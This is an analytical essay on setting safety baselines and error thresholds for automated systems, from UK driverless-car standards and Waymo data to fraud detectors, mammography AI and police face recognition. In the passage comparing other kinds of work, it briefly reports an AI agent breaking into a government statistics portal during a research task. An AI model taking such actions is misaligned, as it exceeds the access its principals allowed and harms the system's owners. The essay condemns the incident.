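When the Commissions consulted on the baselines, 24 of the 89 responses favoured the average driver, 22 the careful driver and 5 the driver who is never at fault. The other 38 proposed variations or something else. Several developers warned that a demanding standard would delay the technology's benefits. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting with cars 5 to 10% better than human drivers and raising the requirement over time. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties, because the industry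 had promised a large reduction. Cycling UK wanted cars that never drive in a way that would lose a human driver points in a driving test.

Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed comparing driverless cars with a competent human driver using the best driver-assistance technology on sale. This seems the fairest comparison for a buyer choosing between two new cars. The standard also gets stricter as ordinary cars improve.

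The Commissions' main worry about using the average driver as the standard was blame. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If driverless cars only had to match the average, one could occasionally drive as badly as a drunk driver, and the regulator would treat the crash as part of an acceptable total. The regulator would then be tolerating driving by a company's car that the law punishes when a person does it. Someone who counts only deaths may not mind this, since a victim is no better off if the driver was sober.

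The Commissions decided the choice was political and left it to ministers, but recommended a measurable standard and a comparison with drivers in Great Britain. Road deaths in some American states and EU countries are more than four times higher, so a car that is safer than the average driver there could still make British roads less safe.

### The standard Britain proposes

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim matters because a fleet with a low crash rate per mile can still make the roads more dangerous, for instance by attracting passengers who would have taken the bus.

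The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposed the lowest standard the Act allows, which is that the vehicles match careful and competent drivers. The department argued that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, that nobody has defined a higher one, and that a stricter rule would delay the safety benefits. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same baseline.

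The Department for Transport had received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations, though none from disability groups. Some respondents thought that matching careful drivers was too modest a standard for machines that don't get tired and can detect more than a person. They also expected the public to demand more of machines than of human drivers. Others warned that a stricter rule would raise costs, keep smaller companies out and discourage investment. One feared that extremely cautious cars would irritate human drivers into taking risks.

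The draft principles describe behaviour rather than crash rates. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the limits of its design. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, police records are incomplete in places, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road.

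Those are good reasons not to demand a crash rate before authorisation, but weaker reasons to leave one out of the standard altogether, since the Act requires the minister to report on the fleet's performance every year. The department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That may not hold, since the driving test also assesses behaviour and some new drivers crash within a month of passing it.

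Two of the ten draft principles cover people outside the car. One calls for improved road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The other requires safe interaction with all road users, particularly those most at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. The department left cyber security, explainability, software updates and passenger safety to other parts of the regulations.

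The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) asked for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries and explicit priority for vulnerable road users. ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft but requested clear definitions and objective metrics in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The minister's written statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), says the principles will go to Parliament in 2027.

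### How much safer people want the cars to be

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The share of those surveyed who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

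The researchers say a graph that the organisers showed participants may have contributed to that increase, raising support beyond what the phrase "careful and competent" would have attracted alone. The graph presented careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", well above the average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Some had assumed that it described about half of all drivers, while others wanted cars to match the top 5%. The sample also wasn't representative of the country.

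None of the Leicester non-drivers thought that most human drivers were careful and competent, whereas most of the drivers in all three places did. This could matter for the standard, because the people most exposed to bad driving seem to have the lowest opinion of the human baseline. Participants also distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers. About two-fifths said they would trust independent certification most, and about one-fifth chose real-world figures for crashes, injuries or deaths.

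Driverless Futures?, a research project that responded to the Law Commissions, cited early research in which a sizeable share of the public wanted driverless cars to be at least 100 times safer than ordinary ones, which is closer to the safety of rail and air travel. It attributed such demands to the novelty of the technology and the passengers' lack of control. These answers show how people feel about an unfamiliar machine, but they may not settle what a regulator should require. If regulators kept driverless cars off the road until they were 100 times safer, the same people would face the risks of human driving in the meantime.

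### When a better average leaves pedestrians worse off

In an invented example, human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 30 of them pedestrians. After driverless cars replace all the drivers, 40 people die each year, 35 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 70 to 5, but walking becomes about 17% more dangerous.

Most residents both walk and ride in cars, so they gain overall. If 10 million people share all these risks equally, each person's yearly chance of death falls from 10 in a million to 4 in a million. But for someone who never gets into a car, the risk rises from 3 in a million to 3.5 in a million. She can object that other people were made safer partly by putting her in more danger. Hansson's test permits a risk only if it belongs to a fair system that benefits the person exposed, so the new cars do not pass it in her case.

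Banning the cars would save 5 pedestrians a year but cause 65 other deaths. To justify a ban, an official would have to count each pedestrian's death as equal to at least 13 others. Some extra weight seems reasonable for people who didn't choose a risk, but only a modest amount.

So the pedestrian's objection doesn't justify a ban, but the operator still has to do something about the five extra deaths. It could slow its cars near busy crossings, which would add a few minutes to passengers' trips. It is fair for passengers to accept this delay because they gained from the change. The regulator could let the cars run on condition that the company brings pedestrian deaths back below 30 by a fixed date.

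British official texts differ on whether this fleet should run. The fleet would pass the Act's test of overall road safety. The Law Commissions, however, expected the standard to reflect the view that no existing group should face greater risks than it does now, and the fleet fails that test. One passage of the consultation paper likewise says that overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety. But the draft principle prohibits only a "disproportionate" increase in risk and doesn't define the word, so a company could argue that five extra deaths are proportionate to 65 fewer. If the government means that no group should be worse off, it should delete "disproportionate".

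Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. If the danger to pedestrians hadn't changed, there would still be 35 or more deaths by chance in about one year in five. For a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, the regulator might wait many years for a reliable answer. Many respondents to the call for evidence therefore wanted companies to report near misses, which are much more common. Some in the industry objected that near misses are of little practical use for judging a system's performance, and another respondent pointed out that there are usually no human figures to compare them with. The second objection is fair when the aim is to compare a system with people, but near-miss reports could still show that a fleet is getting worse at noticing wheelchairs.

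The mix of victims matters especially in London. Transport for London told the Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries there in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A technology that protected every car occupant and nobody else would reduce the combined total by only 15%.

### Waymo's results

So far, Waymo's figures show the opposite of the invented city, with the largest reduction for pedestrians. According to its safety page, the company compares its crashes per million miles driven without a human at the wheel with human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo (2026) includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

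Waymo's peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since published results for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, and then for 271 million. The table gives the reduction in crashes compared with the human benchmark.

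| | 56.7 million miles | 220 million miles | 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 92% | 93% (76 fewer) | 93% (87 fewer) |
| Cyclist injured | 82% | 84% (48 fewer) | 86% (56 fewer) |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 84% (32 fewer) | 82% (36 fewer) |
| Serious injury or worse | 85% | 94% (47 fewer) | 95% |

The figures by road user in the last column come from Waymo, and the 95% comes from Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). According to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over the same 271 million miles than human drivers would have had.

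The percentages are based on small numbers of crashes. If 87 fewer pedestrian crashes is a 93% reduction, the benchmark predicted about 94 and Waymo had about 7. By the same calculation, Waymo had about 9 cyclist crashes and 8 motorcyclist crashes. If the benchmark were exact, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 85 to 97% for pedestrians, 74 to 94% for cyclists and 64 to 92% for motorcyclists. The benchmark is also an estimate, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation for any of these reductions.

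The early figure for serious injuries, an 85% reduction, was much less certain. The Verge reported only two suspected serious injuries in the first 56.7 million miles. If those were two separate crashes, the true reduction could have been from about 45% to 98%. Waymo said it needed more miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries, but the British consultation paper cites the 85% without that caution. By March 2026 the evidence was much stronger, because Waymo had had about 3 serious crashes when the benchmark predicted about 50.

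None of this establishes how many deaths the cars prevent. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and fatal crashes are too rare to compare separately. American drivers as a whole have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average driving over 271 million miles would produce about three, and a fleet could have none by luck. Measuring a difference in deaths directly takes billions of miles. A fleet with so few serious crashes probably kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but a rare software fault could kill several people in one crash without causing lesser injuries first.

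Waymo produces most of these numbers and has an obvious interest in them, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury, though it too used data from Waymo.

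This compares Waymo with average drivers rather than careful ones, so it doesn't directly answer the British question. Up to March 2026, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds, or 18 for every 100 that average drivers have. If careful drivers have 40, as in the invented example above, Waymo has 55% fewer than they do, but if they have 15, Waymo has slightly more. The answer depends on careful drivers' crash rate, which nobody seems to have measured well, perhaps because police don't record how careful the drivers who didn't crash were.

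It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that its members were unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complex streets. Regulators also can't rely on one company's record to approve another's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that, in early data from San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human benchmark and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

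### The case for deploying early

The best-known argument against waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They modelled many possible futures and compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. As the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission summarise the reasoning, slightly safer cars save some lives at once, and the technology can then improve substantially.

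A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and driverless cars do half the driving as soon as the law allows them. They are 10% safer in the first year and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer in the ninth. They therefore save 50 lives in the first year, 100 in the second, and so on up to 450.

| Policy | Lives saved over 15 years |
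|---|---|
| Allow the cars now | 4,950 |
| Wait until they are 90% safer | 3,150 |
| Allow them now, but a scandal leads to a ban from year 3 to year 10 | 2,400 |
| Allow them now, but a scandal leads to a permanent ban from year 3 | 150 |

Waiting leads to 1,800 additional deaths even if the cars improve just as fast in private testing, and to more if they need experience on public roads to improve.

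The last two rows represent the objection that early crashes could destroy public trust. If the only danger is the eight-year ban, early deployment saves more lives on average unless the chance of a ban exceeds about 71%. With a permanent ban, the break-even chance falls to 37.5%. Both figures assume that cars released later would face no scandal, which favors waiting.

Public reactions can be out of proportion to the evidence. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that after a Waymo car and a motorbike collided on London's Old Kent Road in June 2026, many people who saw a photograph online treated it as proof that driverless vehicles are dangerous. But angry posts about one collision are poor evidence that a government would ban the technology for a decade. Trust is a reason to disclose crashes promptly and have them independently investigated, but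 only a weak reason to delay cars that are already much safer.

Fairness is a more serious problem for cars that are only slightly safer. In the simplified model, human drivers would kill 500 people a year in the half of the driving that the cars take over. Suppose 150 of these are pedestrians. Cars that are 10% safer would kill 450 people, but 200 of them could be pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths could rise by a third even as total deaths fall. Cars that are 90% safer would kill 50 people, so even if every victim were a pedestrian, pedestrian deaths would fall by two-thirds. A large improvement in the average therefore limits how badly any sizeable group can fare.

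Residents of the first few cities also bear the risk of sharing the road with the least developed cars, while most of the benefit from what the company learns later goes to people elsewhere. And the argument assumes that the regulator knows the cars are 10% safer. A margin that small could easily be an error in the estimate, in which case the cars might be killing more people than the drivers they replaced.

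Kalra and Groves are convincing about the harm done by waiting for near-perfection, but a 10% safety margin over human drivers looks too thin for a regulator to rely on. On the streets where Waymo has a record, its results are so far above 10% that a regulator hardly has to choose between accepting a thin margin and waiting for a larger one. Regulators do face that choice with each new competitor, and with Waymo itself in a city with different roads.

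### Comparisons in other kinds of work

Much of this applies to any AI system that takes over a human job. A hospital that wants to replace pharmacists with a dose checker should choose its baseline before it sees the results, and should test the pharmacists and the software on the same orders. It should also compare the software with a rested pharmacist who has modern tools, because the alternative to buying the software may be hiring another pharmacist. It needs separate results for children, the elderly and other groups whose error rates might rise while the average falls.

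A system with a lower error rate than the people it replaces can still do more harm if it handles many more cases. Suppose fraud officers check 1,000 honest claimants a year and wrongly flag 2% of them, or 20 people. A program wrongly flags only 0.5%, but because each check costs almost nothing, the agency runs it on 100,000 honest claimants and wrongly flags 500. The agency should compare the number of people wrongly flagged as well as the error rates, and ask what the extra checks achieved.

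The obvious human comparison is sometimes wrong. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was researching medical spending. An honest analyst doing the same research would almost never break into a government system, so the relevant human rate is close to zero, and showing that the agent did less damage than a typical hacker would not excuse the break-in.

Some tasks have no human record to compare with. No police force has employed enough officers to check every passing commuter against a list of suspects 500 times a year, and no human adviser has held millions of conversations a day with the same habits and blind spots in every one. A developer can still test such a system against a person on a single face or a single question, but that test leaves out the scale and the shared errors that create most of the danger. The regulator then has to go back to limiting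 the harm itself, for example by capping each commuter's yearly chance of wrongful arrest, and the operator can't excuse a breach by pointing out that people make mistakes too.

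## Dividing errors between false alarms and misses

Even under a strict limit on errors, somebody has to decide which errors to allow. In benefit-fraud detection, a false alarm can cost an honest family its income, while a miss costs the treasury a payment. Unless an agency gets better information about each claim, it can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses.

### How the decision threshold works

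Most detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen level, called the decision threshold. The scores of honest and fraudulent claims overlap, since an honest cleaner with three employers can look like someone who is hiding a job. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The table gives three threshold settings for an invented detector that checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

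| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 20 | 19,800 | 95% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 85% |
| High | 300 | 700 | 20 | 6% |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, A the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. If the agency flags the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × A. If it lets the claim through, the expected harm is p × M. Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p) × A ≤ p × M, which rearranges to p ≥ A/(A + M). The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived an equivalent rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

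The rule requires a real probability, and many systems' scores aren't probabilities. If only 60% of the claims that score 0.9 turn out to be fraudulent, the agency has to convert the scores to probabilities before it uses the formula. It can do this by investigating a random sample of claims at each score.

### Whose costs count

Suppose a missed fraud costs the agency 1 unit and a false accusation costs the accused family 10, because the agency stops its payments for months. The agency should flag a claim only if the probability of fraud is at least 10/11, or 0.91. But a false accusation costs the agency only 0.1, for a letter and some of an official's time. If it counts only its own costs, its threshold is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, and it will flag claims that are ten times as likely to be honest as fraudulent.

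When the family's loss is counted, the high setting in the table is the best of the three. Its 20 false alarms and 700 misses cost 900 units, compared with 49,600 for the middle setting. Flagging nobody would cost 1,000, so even at its best setting the detector is barely worth having. When only the agency's own costs are counted, the middle setting is best, at 595 units compared with 702 for the high setting. Choosing the middle setting saves the agency 107 units and costs honest families 49,300.

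Nobody at the agency has to be callous for this to happen, since the families' losses never appear in its accounts.

Giving a false accusation a weight of 10 also has a long history. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about criminal punishment, but stopping a poor family's income can hurt more than many fines.

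An official might give extra weight to people who never chose the risk, as the earlier comparison of braking settings did. Multiplying the harm to the family by 1.25 raises the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.93. Leaving that harm out would affect the threshold far more than changing its exact weight.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At the middle setting, the detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, yet about 85% of its flags are wrong. This is because the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is only 1%. Out of 100,000 claims, the detector correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims.

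If 20% of claims were fraudulent, only 18% of the same detector's flags would be wrong. A supplier who tests it on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims can truthfully report that about 95% of its flags were right. An agency that buys the detector expecting the same result will find that a larger share of its flags are wrong if fewer than half of its claims are fraudulent.

How much it matters that 85% of flags are wrong depends on what the agency does after a flag. If an official spends ten minutes checking payslips while the family still gets its money, A might be only 0.05 and the threshold about 0.05. The agency can therefore use a low threshold for this kind of review and a much higher one for stopping payments. It makes a serious mistake when it treats a flag that justifies a review as proof of fraud.

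### Breast screening: one patient can suffer either error

In breast screening, a false alarm means more tests and some anxious days for a healthy woman, while a miss gives a cancer more time to grow. Since the same woman could suffer either error, it makes sense to ask how she would trade one against the other.

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of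 Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

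The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger, but most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. Treating those cancers harms the patient, and no test can show that the treatment was unnecessary. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring.

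A lower threshold alone couldn't have produced this result, because it would have increased false alarms as well as detections. The software seems to have helped radiologists tell cancers from harmless shadows, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a slightly higher recall rate with AI (2.2% compared with 2.0%) but the same false-positive rate of 1.5%.

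A specificity of 98.5% means about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, compared with 6.4 cancers found, so roughly 70% of the women the clinic calls back don't have cancer. Many women would presumably accept that, because a second appointment is much less harmful than a late diagnosis.

### Police face recognition: passers-by and victims

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a police camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to likely matches. A false alarm can lead officers to stop an innocent passer-by. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). A miss leaves a wanted person free, and that person may go on to harm someone else. Thompson cannot speak for that victim about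 how to trade off the two errors.

The clearest recent test figures are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The evaluation used footage from 2022, when 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, each walked past cameras about ten times among the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory ran the footage through Corsight's software with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photos. It then estimated the false-alert rate for a more realistic list of 18,000, assuming that a tenth of the photos would produce about a tenth of the false alerts.

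The last two columns apply the laboratory's rates to an invented crowd of 100,000 people, 70 of whom are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False-alert rate | Wanted people found in the crowd | False alerts in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 66 | 120 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 64 | 53 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 63 | 18 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 61 | 5 |

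Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 produces about 7 more false alerts for each extra wanted person found. Lowering it from 55 to 50 produces about 21, and from 50 to 45 about 46. A force that chooses 50 over 55 is in effect treating a missed suspect as at least 21 times as bad as a false alert. That may be reasonable if the suspect is wanted for rape and the officer can clear up the mistake in a minute, but not if the suspect has missed a court date for shoplifting. So it would make sense to use different thresholds for different people on the watchlist.

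The false alerts were unevenly distributed. The next table gives the rates for the full list of 180,000 photos, so for a list of 18,000 they would be about a tenth as high.

| Group | False alerts at 40 | At 45 | At 50 | At 55 | Wanted people recognised at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 88% |
| Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 94% |
| Asian women | 4.34% | 0.75% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
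| Asian men | 2.00% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 92% |
| White women | 0.24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| White men | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0% | 0% | 86% |

The National Physical Laboratory considers the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences are not statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts at that setting, involving three volunteers, so it had little chance of detecting a difference. Given the pattern at lower thresholds, some gap probably remains at 55, though it would affect few people. There were no false alerts at 61 and above.

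National guidance from the College of Policing suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. With 18,000 photos and a threshold of 50, the software meets this limit on average, with a false alert rate of 1 in 1,900, but the estimated rate for Black women is about 1 in 375.

### What happens on the street

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses different software, made by NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested it for the National Physical Laboratory. Biometric Update reports that the test found no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.62. NEC's and Corsight's scores use different scales, so NEC's 0.64 can't be compared with Corsight's 55 or 60.

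The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 295 deployments up to 16 October, all at a threshold of 0.64. The cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,900 alerts, roughly half of which led to an arrest. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, or about 1 for every 270,000 faces. Because the false-alarm rate was so low, more than 99% of alerts appear to have been right, although wanted people were even rarer in these crowds than frauds were in the invented example.

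The national guidance is far more lenient. At the rate it allows, 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, the Met's cameras would have produced 4,600 false alerts, and most alerts would have been wrong. The guidance also doesn't limit misses, and nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the Met's cameras unrecognised.

A low number of false alerts doesn't settle whether a system is biased. In the year to September 2025 the Met had 10 false alerts, 8 of which involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Met called this a very small sample and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Yet even if 40% of the people passing the cameras were Black, at least 8 of 10 false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about once in 80 such years. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after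 study finds racial bias* reported that Essex Police paused its cameras after a Cambridge study in which four of the six misidentified people were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't make the cameras worthwhile everywhere either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial that produced one false match and no arrests. Neither A nor M includes the privacy of the people the cameras correctly ignored, so the force has to weigh that separately.

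### Who chose the police threshold

Police also use retrospective face recognition, which searches custody photos for a match to a suspect's picture, for example from CCTV. It has a worse record. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the national police database's software and found false-positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Liberty Investigates reports that police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

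Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey found that the share of searches with a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

The fall from 56% to 14% counts wrong matches along with right ones, so it doesn't show how many criminals the higher threshold would have missed. The forces could have found that out by searching for people whose identity they already knew. They could see the leads they had lost but had no similar count of the innocent people whom officers no longer questioned. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use after the reversal.

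In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A national rollout was planned, but no act of Parliament dealt specifically with the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promised such an act, independent testing for bias, a code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also said that new software for retrospective searches would be available from 2027. It set no maximum rate for false alarms or misses. The code could require each force to publish its threshold, the false-alert rate for each group, and the number of extra false alerts it accepts to find one more suspect.

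### Benefit fraud: the state gains and claimants lose

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system applied fixed rules to find mismatches between records from claimants and employers, so it was simple automation rather than AI that learns from data. For nearly two years, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and it could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

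The state then demanded the money back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 of the findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that about 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The 85% matches the invented detector's figure only by coincidence, but in both cases the flags were far too weak as evidence to justify a punishment.

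The penalties made the incentives worse than in the invented example. If an agency collects a penalty from an innocent person and keeps it, A is negative. By the agency's own accounting, flagging someone is then always better than not flagging them, however unlikely the fraud, until appeals, lawsuits or scandal make A positive again.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used even simpler arithmetic and no AI. It divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no job, so the scheme could send her a debt notice even though she had reported everything correctly. The method worked for people with steady pay, so its errors fell on those with irregular work.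 The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to choose which applications officials should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned in January 2021.

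The model was only part of the problem. Officials also selected families in other ways and applied a very harsh repayment rule, which greatly increased A. Even if a model is good enough to choose which files lead to a friendly phone call, it can be a terrible way to choose which families face a penalty that ruins them financially.

### Why groups can't have equal error rates of every kind

Equal error rates for every group, a natural requirement to propose in response to these cases, are often impossible when the groups have different base rates. In an invented example, a detector checks 1,000 claimants with irregular pay and 1,000 with regular pay.

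| | Irregular pay | Regular pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds caught | 160 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 950 (1.1%) |
| Flags that are right | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The detector catches the same share of frauds in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But an honest person with irregular pay is nearly five times as likely to be falsely accused as an honest person with regular pay. The agency could equalise the false-alarm rates by flagging 37 or 38 more honest people with regular pay, but then fewer than half of the flags in that group would be right. It could also raise the threshold for people with irregular pay, but it would then miss more of their frauds.

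Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If b is the base rate, v the share of flags that are right and h the share of frauds caught, the false-alarm rate equals b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × h. If two groups have the same v and h but different b, their false-alarm rates must also differ, unless every flag is right or the system catches nobody. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score means the same probability in each group, then the average score of guilty members, of innocent members, or of both must differ between the groups, unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

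Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23% of white people. The developer of COMPAS replied that a given score was about equally reliable for both groups. These claims could both be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

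People who want equal false-alarm rates argue that an honest person shouldn't face more accusations because other people in the same group commit more fraud. Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), focused on people who deserve a good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, and argued that they should have the same chance of approval in every group. In breast screening, this would mean giving women with cancer the same chance of detection whatever their background.

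Others, including the philosopher Brian Hedden in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), hold that unequal error rates don't by themselves show that a predictor is unfair. The threshold formula partly supports this view. If A and M are the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and an agency that used a lower threshold for people with regular pay would be accusing them on weaker evidence.

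The argument is sound if the probabilities are right, but these often come from records of past investigations. If an agency has spent years checking foreign parents more closely than Dutch ones, it will have found more of their mistakes, and a model trained on its files will overestimate their risk. A false accusation may also harm one group more. If it does 30 times as much harm as a miss when the family has no savings, and twice as much when the family is better off, their thresholds should be 0.97 and 0.67.

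For accusations and stopped payments, capping the false-alarm rate for every group seems better than requiring equal rates across groups. An agency can equalise rates by harming more people in the group with the lower rate, whereas meeting a cap requires it to reduce false alarms in any group above the limit. If the cap lets too much fraud through, the agency should get better information about people with irregular incomes, such as fortnightly pay records, before it accuses more of them. For screening, where a miss is usually the worse error, the same reasoning supports a minimum detection rate for every group.

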